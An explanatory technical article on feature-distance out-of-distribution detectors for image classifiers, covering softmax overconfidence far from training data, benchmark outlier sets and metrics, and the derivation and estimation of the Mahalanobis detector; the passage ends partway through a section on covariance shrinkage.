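# Mahalanobis and Nearest-Neighbor Distance Detectors in Deep Feature Space

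## What is a feature-distance detector?

A feature-distance detector flags inputs that are unlike a neural network's training data. An image classifier needs such a check because it assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". A classifier trained on only ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten, sometimes with near-certainty. The detector takes the list of numbers that the network computes from a new picture and measures how far it is from the lists computed from the training pictures. If the distance is too large, the system rejects the picture. It can then ask a human, steer toward a safe state or give no prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

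### Features, logits and softmax

A classifier has two parts. The first and much larger part, the feature extractor, turns an input $x$ into a vector of features $f(x)$. Unless another layer is named, "features" here means the activations of the penultimate layer. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network common in this research, has 512 features, and SwinV2-B, a larger transformer, has 1,024.

The second part is a single linear layer. For each class $c$ it holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it computes one score per class, the logit:

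$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and scales them to sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.936. Logits of 15, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Some detectors are designed to recover the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

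### The detection task

What counts as an outlier depends on the classifier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering some 40 detection methods, defines an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true class is not among the training classes. A photograph of a dog, however blurry, is therefore in-distribution for a classifier that has a dog class. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an outlier must not contain an object from any training class, even in the background.

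The detector itself is simple in outline. It computes a score $S(x)$ that rises as the input looks less familiar, compares it with a threshold $\lambda$, and rejects the input if $S(x) \geq \lambda$. (Many papers flip the sign, so that high scores mean familiar inputs and the detector rejects low ones. Nothing else changes.)

To set the threshold, one computes the scores of in-distribution images and picks the $\lambda$ that accepts a chosen share of them, usually 95%. This requires no outliers, which matters because whoever deploys the system seldom knows which outliers it will encounter.

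Some methods break this rule when choosing their other settings. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and chose the detector settings that worked best on them, though they report that the choice of tuning outliers made little difference. Zhang and colleagues tune on outlier classes that do not appear in the test. Older results may therefore be somewhat better than the same methods would achieve on outliers nobody had anticipated.

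Most of the detectors discussed here are post-hoc, meaning they are added to a trained network without changing its weights. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that this is practical because the best classifiers are pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, and few users could repeat that training just to add a detector.

### Scores from the output and distances in feature space

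An output-based score uses only the logits or the softmax probabilities. Four of them recur as points of comparison:

- Maximum softmax probability is the softmax confidence itself, with low values counting as suspicious. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it.
- Maximum logit is the largest $z_c$ before softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends it for classifiers with many classes, since the number of classes does not affect an unnormalized score.
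- Energy is $-\log \sum_c \exp(z_c)$, which draws on all the logits and keeps their overall level. Low energy means a familiar input.
- ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the softmax confidence. It then reads off the confidence, which tends to rise more for in-distribution images than for outliers.

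The overall level of the logits can help distinguish inputs that softmax confidence barely separates. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) put a familiar image and a house number through a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies, which reflect the overall level of the logits, were −11.19 and −7.11. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, because some classes receive high logits whatever the input.

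A feature distance is computed from $f(x)$, before the final layer. In a ten-class ResNet-18, the final linear layer reduces 512 features to ten logits, so two inputs can have very different features but identical logits. No output-based score can separate two such inputs. A distance in feature space can in principle, but whether it does in practice depends on how the network arranges its features and on the choice of distance.

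Feature-distance detectors measure how far an input's features are from the training features in two main ways. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class and takes the distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the typical spread around those means. The nearest-neighbor score stores the training features and takes the distance to the k-th closest one, without fitting anything.

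The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published the distance named after him in 1936, long before deep learning. Research on out-of-distribution detection for deep classifiers developed around Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline, which appeared online in 2016 and at a conference in 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Lee, Lee and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features of deep networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Nearest-neighbor scoring became prominent when Sun, Ming and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022).

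### FPR95 and AUROC

Papers in this field report most of their evidence as two numbers. The first is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where "positive" means accepted as in-distribution. In a test with 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 950 of the in-distribution images. If it also accepts 300 of the outliers, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and a detector that scored images at random would get about 95%.

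Some early papers instead report the true negative rate at the same threshold, which is 100% minus FPR95, or 70% in the example. Lee and colleagues report a rate of 90.9%, up from ODIN's 45.6%, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 with pictures of scenes as outliers. This is equivalent to a drop in FPR95 from 54.4% to 9.1%. OpenOOD v1.5 differs in a more misleading way, because it treats the outliers as the positive class. Its false positives are therefore familiar images wrongly rejected, and its FPR figures are not directly comparable with those of papers that use the definition above.

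The second number, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlying score than a random in-distribution input. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold and, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, is the same whichever class is called positive.

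FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently because FPR95 measures performance at one threshold, while AUROC summarizes it over the whole range. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures of textures as outliers, Liu and colleagues found that energy had a better FPR95 than softmax confidence (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%).

Neither FPR95 nor AUROC depends on how rare outliers are. If ten of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches about seven of them and also rejects about 500 ordinary inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in frequency, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on frequency. Most comparisons of feature distances still rely on FPR95 and AUROC, which rank detectors reasonably well but don't show how many false alarms a deployed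 system would raise.

### Near and far outliers

A detector's score means little without knowing which outliers it was tested on. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes include mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles, CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats, trucks and the like are near-OOD inputs, because their classes are new but similar in kind to the training classes. Far-OOD inputs differ plainly from the training images in both content and style. An example is testing a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 on SVHN, a set of digits from street-view photographs of house numbers.

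The gap in difficulty can be large. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that the best earlier AUROC for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 was close to 99% when the outliers came from SVHN, but around 85% when they came from CIFAR-10. They also tried the harder task themselves, picking CIFAR-10 images out of a mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and estimated human performance at 96%. This slightly overstates human performance, since they had to keep only the ten CIFAR-10 classes in mind, not the hundred classes the network had learned.

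*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also differing obviously in style. The two CIFAR sets fit the near-OOD description well because both come from the same larger collection of small web images, so resolution and general appearance give a detector little help.

Near-OOD sets are not always harder than far-OOD sets, however. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results for CIFAR-100, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 80.27% on the near-OOD sets and 77.76% on the far-OOD sets. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are harder by construction. Its thousand classes cover so much that dividing the outlier sets by content would be arbitrary, so Zhang and colleagues divided them by how well existing detectors did on them.

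### The test sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. Either can serve as the in-distribution set, with the other or SVHN as the outliers. ImageNet-1K, the large-scale counterpart, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually pair it with five outlier sets, all of which *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses.

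| Outlier set for ImageNet-1K | Contents | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Images that do show an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, each checked by hand | near | none, by design |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger parent of ImageNet-1K | near | 41.6% |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | far | 2.5% |
| OpenImages-O | 17,632 varied photographs that human labelers judged to be outliers | far | 4.9% |
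| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as stripes | far | 25.6% |

The last column comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who checked 400 random images from each of the older sets and then built NINCO as a clean replacement. Some images in the older sets show ImageNet classes. For example, the "striped" images in Textures often show a zebra. If a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts that as a mistake. This affects better classifiers most, since they are more likely to recognize the zebra.

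The errors also bias comparisons between kinds of detector. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabeled images from four popular sets and retested a vision transformer, FPR95 improved for both softmax confidence and a Mahalanobis detector, but more for the Mahalanobis detector on every set. On Species, a set of animal, plant and fungus photographs in which more than half the sampled images were not outliers, FPR95 improved by 25.6% for softmax confidence and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis detector. The size of the effect will vary with other networks. Still, a high FPR95 on SSB-hard is partly due to flaws in the set itself, and NINCO is the more trustworthy where the near-OOD sets disagree.

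## Why can a classifier be confident about inputs far from its training data?

Softmax confidence measures how far one logit leads the others, and this lead can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that it almost always does for a large family of networks.

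### Confidence along a ray

The theorem applies to ReLU networks. ReLU is the function $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Between ReLU steps, these networks only multiply by weights and add constants. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are all operations of this kind, and the theorem also covers max pooling.

The proof starts from the fact that such a network is affine in pieces, meaning that within each piece it only multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on (its value passes through) or off (its value becomes zero). As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network reduces to

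$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

where $V$ has one row $v_c$ for each class. Each pattern holds on a region of input space with flat sides. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so there are finitely many regions.

For an input $x$, the points $\alpha x$ trace a ray from the origin as the number $\alpha$ grows. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can't come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.

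In this last region every logit is a straight line in $\alpha$. If class $k$ has the steepest one, its lead over another class $l$ is

$$z_k - z_l = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)^\top x + (a_k - a_l)$$

which grows linearly. The softmax probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} \exp(-(z_k - z_l))}$$

and each term in the sum shrinks toward zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes, with logits $3\alpha + 1$ and $2.5\alpha + 4$ in the last region. The first logit exceeds the second by $0.5\alpha - 3$. At $\alpha = 20$ the difference is 7, and the confidence is 0.999. At $\alpha = 40$ it is 17, and the confidence is about $1 - 4 \times 10^{-8}$. This calculation does not use the training data. Those data all lie within a finite distance of the origin, so a point far enough along the ray is far from all of them.

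The theorem's one condition is that no region's $V$ contains two identical rows. Two classes with identical rows would have logits that change at the same rate along every ray, so if those logits were the largest, the gap between them would stay constant and the confidence would level off below 1. Even with distinct rows, the largest logits can grow at the same rate in a few exceptional directions, so the result holds for almost every input rather than all. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant, and they know of no way to make a network violate it on purpose.

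### Temperature, rejection and averaging

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$, as ODIN does, divides the lead by $T$, but the lead still grows linearly. With $T = 1{,}000$, the example above needs a larger $\alpha$ to reach high confidence. At $\alpha = 20{,}000$, the lead after division is about 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. ODIN also shifts the pixels toward higher confidence, which doesn't help with inputs whose confidence is already too high.

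A reject option, which lets the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, fails on inputs far from the training data because the confidence there is close to 1. An ordinary "none of these" class doesn't solve the problem either. It adds one more row to $V$, but this row is not guaranteed to give the steepest logit far from the data.

Averaging several networks can lower the confidence, but it doesn't make the uncertainty keep rising with distance. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied what happens when a single input value, such as a reading in a patient's record, grows without limit. They proved that four common uncertainty measures, including the entropy of the prediction and the variance between networks, then settle at fixed levels. This holds for ensembles and dropout sampling, which averages several passes through one network with random units switched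 off. The proof requires that no entry of $V$ be zero in any network's last region. In a two-dimensional test problem, about 6.3% of the plotted points did not meet this requirement.

The fixed level need not be full confidence. Bayesian ReLU networks average over many plausible settings of the weights. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), their confidence approaches a constant below 1, though not necessarily the even split that would express complete ignorance.

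The theorem doesn't cover many current networks. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, rescales the activations for each input, which bounds the logits. The confidence then can't approach 1 in the limit, although the bound may still allow values very close to 1. Batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, bounds the logits on the training set but not on inputs arbitrarily far from it.

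### A classifier built on distances

High confidence far from the data is not a property of all classifiers, or of softmax as such. A radial basis function network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the $N$ training inputs $x_i$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_{ki} \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2)$$

Each training input contributes a bump whose height for class $k$ is $\beta_{ki}$ and whose width depends on $\gamma$. Far from all the training inputs, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$.

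Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training input, and let $B$ be the largest total difference between the bump heights of any two classes. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{B}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $B = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this gives a distance of about 2.64. Beyond that distance, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Hein and colleagues say that finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee is a very important open problem.

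A feature-distance detector flags the inputs in the theorem without changing the ReLU network. For confidence to tend to 1 along a ray, the top logit's lead over the others must grow without limit. Because the final layer's weights are fixed, the features must then grow without limit too, so they move ever farther from the training features.

### A two-dimensional example

The difference between confidence and distance is easiest to see with two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and two classes. Let the logits be $z_1 = f_1$ and $z_2 = -f_1$, so that the final layer uses only the first feature. The first class has its mean at (2, 0). For $f_1 \geq 0$ the confidence is

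$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2f_1)}$$

| Features | Logits | Confidence | Distance from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 0 |
| (2, 10) | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 10 |
| (20, 0) | 20, −20 | almost exactly 1 | 18 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The final layer doesn't use the second feature, so the classifier is as confident at the point (2, 10) as it is at the class mean, 10 units away. Any score computed only from the classifier's outputs is therefore the same at both points.

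At (20, 0) the point has moved along the direction that the final layer does use, and confidence has risen with distance. Energy and maximum logit also fail here. The largest logit has risen from 2 to 20 and the energy has fallen from about −2 to −20, so by both scores the point looks more familiar than the class mean. A Gaussian model of the two classes would include a term for overall distance, but with a tied covariance this term is the same for both classes, so softmax cancels it.

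The origin is the opposite case. It is only 2 units from the class mean, but the classifier assigns equal probability to every class there. A softmax detector would give an outlier with features near the origin a high outlier score, while a distance detector would give it a fairly ordinary one.

### Evidence from images

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the result doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments are needed to determine whether classifiers are overconfident on actual images.

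They trained networks on four image sets and measured the average softmax confidence on unrelated images and on noise. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half had random pixel values. They blurred all the noise images and then stretched the contrast.

| Training set | Confidence on its own test images | Confidence on unrelated images | Confidence on noise | FPR95 on noise |
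|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.654 (clothing) | 0.463 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.800 (SVHN) | 0.825 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.570 (SVHN) | 0.614 | 92.8% |

In every row the network was less confident on outliers than on its own test images, so softmax confidence carries information about whether an input is an outlier. But confidence on outliers was still far above the 0.1 that an even split would give for ten classes, or the 0.01 for a hundred. The MNIST network's confidence separated noise from digits perfectly, while the CIFAR-100 network's confidence detected outliers hardly better than chance.

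The results were much worse when Hein and colleagues adjusted each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3 to maximize the networks' confidence. Average confidence reached 1.000 for all four networks, and FPR95 was at least 99.9%, even though the adjusted images still looked like noise.

They also tried the theorem's own construction, multiplying random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. At a factor of 8.1, this sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with scattered specks. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still had confidence above 95%, so the construction also works on valid images, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

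Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained a second set of networks to assign equal probability to every class on the highest-confidence noise they could find near each noise image. For CIFAR-10, the average confidence on this noise fell from 1.000 to 0.112. However, the confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.764, and scaling the noise by a median factor of 45.3 still produced 99.9% confidence.

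### Outliers with small features

Networks often become less confident under changes milder than noise chosen to fool them, which is an extreme test. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. The more easily a small separate model could tell the shifted data from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant. That constant was roughly the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data.

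Their explanation is that each layer's weights respond mainly to the limited set of directions that the training data occupy. Shifted inputs fall partly outside those directions, so their activations shrink from layer to layer, and the constants that the layers add come to dominate the output. In the two-dimensional example, this corresponds to moving toward the origin, where the confidence is 0.5.

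The theorem still holds, but this finding limits how well it describes ordinary outliers. The theorem is about inputs whose features become very large, whereas the shifts in these experiments tended to make features smaller. Most of the shifted images still showed the training classes in a different style, so they were not outliers under the OpenOOD definition. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and say they can't yet predict when the pattern will hold. Müller and Hein likewise found that the features of outliers are not smaller in general.

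Where the features do shrink, a distance detector can accept inputs that softmax confidence rejects. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject, including plain black, white and gray ones that a broken or covered camera might produce. They count a detector as failing on a set if its FPR95 exceeds 10%. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, softmax confidence rejected every black, white and gray image, while the Mahalanobis detector accepted every one. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, however, the Mahalanobis detector rejected them all. Softmax confidence also failed on another of the synthetic sets, accepting 60.5% of the images with a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K.

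Müller and Hein trace the Mahalanobis failures to the length of the feature vectors. An image with little variation tends to produce small activations, which give a short feature vector and a small Mahalanobis distance. On three networks, the detector failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 sets. After they rescaled every feature vector to length one, it failed on none.

A distance detector can miss an unusual input because its features are small, but also because they are close to those of a training input. Training rewards the network for separating the classes, which does not require every difference between inputs to appear in the features. If a network has learned to ignore some property of an image, two images that differ only in that property will have the same features, however different they look. In the extreme case, called feature collapse, clearly different inputs have nearly the same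 features, so no distance computed from those features can separate them. For this reason, some networks include constraints meant to preserve distances between inputs.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

It is also possible to repair the classifier itself. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines it with a second network that judges whether an input is in-distribution, and proves that the confidence of the combination falls as inputs move away from the training data. Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for outliers, with a logit of an unusual form:

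$$z_{K+1}(x) = w^\top f(x)^2 + b$$

Here $f(x)^2$ is each feature squared separately, and all the weights in $w$ must be positive. The ordinary logits grow at most linearly with the features, while the extra class's logit grows quadratically, so the extra class has the largest logit once the features are large enough.

Adding such a class to the two-dimensional example, with both weights at 0.1 and $b = -5$, corrects both of softmax's mistakes. At the class mean (2, 0), the extra class has a logit of −4.6 and a probability of about 0.1%. At (2, 10), its logit is 5.4 and its probability is 97%. At (20, 0), its logit is 35, compared with 20 for the first class, and its probability is almost 1.

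Rashid and colleagues prove two guarantees about what happens as an input is scaled up. No original class's probability can tend to 1, whatever the network's architecture. For ReLU networks, under a condition similar to the original theorem's, the extra class's probability tends to 1 for almost every input. Neither guarantee covers inputs with small features. At the origin in the example, the extra class has a probability of only 0.3%.

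The method relies on training to detect outliers of that kind. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images as examples of the extra class, either from the start of training or while fine-tuning an existing network, so this is not a post-hoc detector. They compared it with softmax confidence, a set of Gaussians fitted to the features, and an ordinary extra class trained on the same outlier images. The far-away inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. The more realistic test averaged results over six sets of unrelated images and ordinary noise.

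| Detector (FPR95) | CIFAR-10, far-away noise | CIFAR-10, six outlier sets | CIFAR-100, six outlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100.0% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Gaussians fitted to features | 0.0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The results on far-away inputs match the theory. Softmax confidence accepted all of these inputs, and the Gaussians and the squared features rejected all of them. The theory gives no guarantee for the ordinary extra class, and its results varied widely between training runs. On the six more realistic sets, the extra class performed about equally well with or without squared features. Squaring the features solves the problem in the theorem, but most of the improvement on realistic outliers probably comes from the 300,000 training examples.

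## How does the Mahalanobis detector work?

Like the modified extra class, the Mahalanobis detector uses a score that grows with the square of the features, but it doesn't require retraining the network. It uses only averages and a covariance matrix, which anyone with the training data can compute from the trained network's features.

### Fitting and scoring

Lee and colleagues run all $N$ labeled training inputs through the network and record their features. For each class $c$, with $N_c$ training inputs, they compute the mean:

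$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} f(x_i)$$

They then subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (f(x_i) - \mu_c)(f(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds each feature's variance around the class means, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of features. This tied covariance is the average of the individual class covariances, weighted by class size.

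For a new input, the detector computes the squared distance to each class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$D_c(x) = (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c), \qquad S(x) = \min_c D_c(x)$$

It rejects the input if $S(x)$ reaches the threshold $\lambda$.

The class with the smallest distance can also serve as a prediction. These predictions were about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Adding a class requires only its mean and a small update to $\Sigma$. Lee and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the others one at a time. On a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, the Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for an updated softmax layer and 32.9% for Euclidean distance to the class means.

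A conference reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues noted that it left out memory and computing costs. With $C$ classes and $d$ features, the detector stores $Cd$ numbers for the means and $d^2$ for the matrix, regardless of the number of training images. This is about 267,000 numbers, or roughly 1 MB, for a ten-class ResNet-18, and about 2.1 million, or 8 MB, for SwinV2-B with 1,000 classes.

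Fitting takes one pass over the training set and one matrix inversion. *TrustMix* (2026) calls this computation negligible next to training. Scoring one input takes about $Cd^2$ multiplications if the detector evaluates the formula separately for each class, which is about a billion for SwinV2-B. Transforming the features once (whitening) reduces this to $d^2 + Cd$, or about 2 million.

### The derivation from Gaussian classes

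The motivation comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian and derives the class probabilities from that model. Suppose the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\pi_c$ be the share of inputs in class $c$. The log density of a feature vector $f$ under class $c$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}D_c$ plus a constant. The constant depends only on $\Sigma$, so it is the same for every class, and the nearest class is also the one with the highest density. Multiplying out the distance gives

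$$D_c = f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f - 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given the features is

$$p(c \mid f) = \frac{\pi_c \exp(-\tfrac{1}{2} D_c)}{\sum_j \pi_j \exp(-\tfrac{1}{2} D_j)}$$

The term $f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f$ does not involve the class. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is

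$$p(c \mid f) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f + b_c)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top f + b_j)}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

If the features of each class are Gaussian with a tied covariance, the class posterior is exactly a linear layer followed by softmax. With a separate covariance for each class, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and would not cancel.

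The canceled term, $f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f$, indicates when a point is far from every class. It grows quadratically as $f$ moves away from all the means, while the other terms grow at most linearly, so every $D_c$ becomes large.

The converse does not follow, because a softmax classifier can have features that are not Gaussian. Softmax gives the probability of each class at a given point in feature space, but it doesn't determine how often features fall there. One could scatter points in any non-Gaussian pattern and label each one at random with the softmax probabilities, and the classifier's probabilities would still be exactly right. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only that the features "might" follow the Gaussian model.

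Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) argue in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* that a tied covariance is implausible. The final layer multiplies features by weight vectors, so its decisions depend largely on the features' direction, and each class tends to stretch outward from the origin in its own direction. In a two-feature network trained on handwritten digits, the shared ellipses fitted the classes badly. Müller and Hein found clear departures from the Gaussian model in several large modern networks, and they connect these departures to variation in the length of the feature vectors.

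Lee and colleagues assumed that the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance. They supported this with a plot of ten well-separated CIFAR-10 classes and with the accuracy of the nearest-mean classifier. A reviewer objected that this evidence tested neither the Gaussian shape nor the shared covariance. The objection is fair because both pieces of evidence concern which class mean is nearest, whereas a detector depends on how the density falls off around the means. The detector can still work without Gaussian features, as long as outliers tend to have larger distances than in-distribution inputs.

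### Distance in units of spread

Take a single class with mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. The squared distance is

$$D = \frac{f_1^2}{4} + \frac{f_2^2}{0.25}$$

The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean. The standard deviations along the two axes are 2 and 0.5, so the first point is 1.5 standard deviations away and the second is 6, which gives squared Mahalanobis distances of 2.25 and 36. If the class were Gaussian, about 32% of its points would have a squared distance above 2.25, and about one in 66 million would have one above 36.

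Whitening rescales the features so that ordinary distance gives the same answer. Here it divides the first feature by 2 and the second by 0.5, which moves the points to (1.5, 0) and (0, 6), with squared lengths of 2.25 and 36. If features are correlated, whitening first rotates them onto axes along which they are not. These axes are the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $\Sigma$, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The squared distance becomes

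$$D_c = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(u_i^\top (f - \mu_c))^2}{\lambda_i}$$

A small movement along a low-variance direction can add more to the Mahalanobis distance than a large movement along a high-variance one. Whitening also reduces computation, because the detector whitens the class means once in advance and each new input once, and then needs only ordinary Euclidean distances.

With 512 features, typical distances are larger than the two-dimensional example suggests. If the features are truly Gaussian, each whitened coordinate is a standard normal variable, whose square has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared distance to an input's own class mean is the sum of $d$ such squares, one per feature, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For 512 features, the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. About 95% of inputs should have squared distances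 between 448 and 576, and almost none should be close to the class mean, yet the detector ranks an input exactly at a class mean as the most familiar.

*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets the threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which requires no held-out data. For 512 features, the threshold that accepts 95% of inputs would be about 566. Real features are not Gaussian, so a threshold set on held-out inputs is safer.

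The more features there are, the farther away an outlier has to be for the detector to separate it from normal data. Shifting a Gaussian by $r$ whitened units raises its average squared distance by $r^2$. A shift of 8 therefore adds 64, which is two standard deviations of the squared distance with 512 features but only about one with 2,000. Adding features that carry no information about the outliers makes the outliers harder to detect.

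### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. With $N$ samples in $C$ classes, the tied estimate has at most $N - C$ nonzero eigenvalues. If $N - C$ is less than the number of features $d$, the matrix is singular. The estimated variance is then zero in some directions, and the distance formula would divide by zero.

A common workaround for a singular covariance matrix is the pseudo-inverse, which gives directions with zero variance a weight of zero. Even a large movement along them then has no effect on the distance. If the matrix is instead nearly singular, an eigenvalue that is too small by chance gives its direction an enormous weight.

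Shrinkage is a better remedy. It mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

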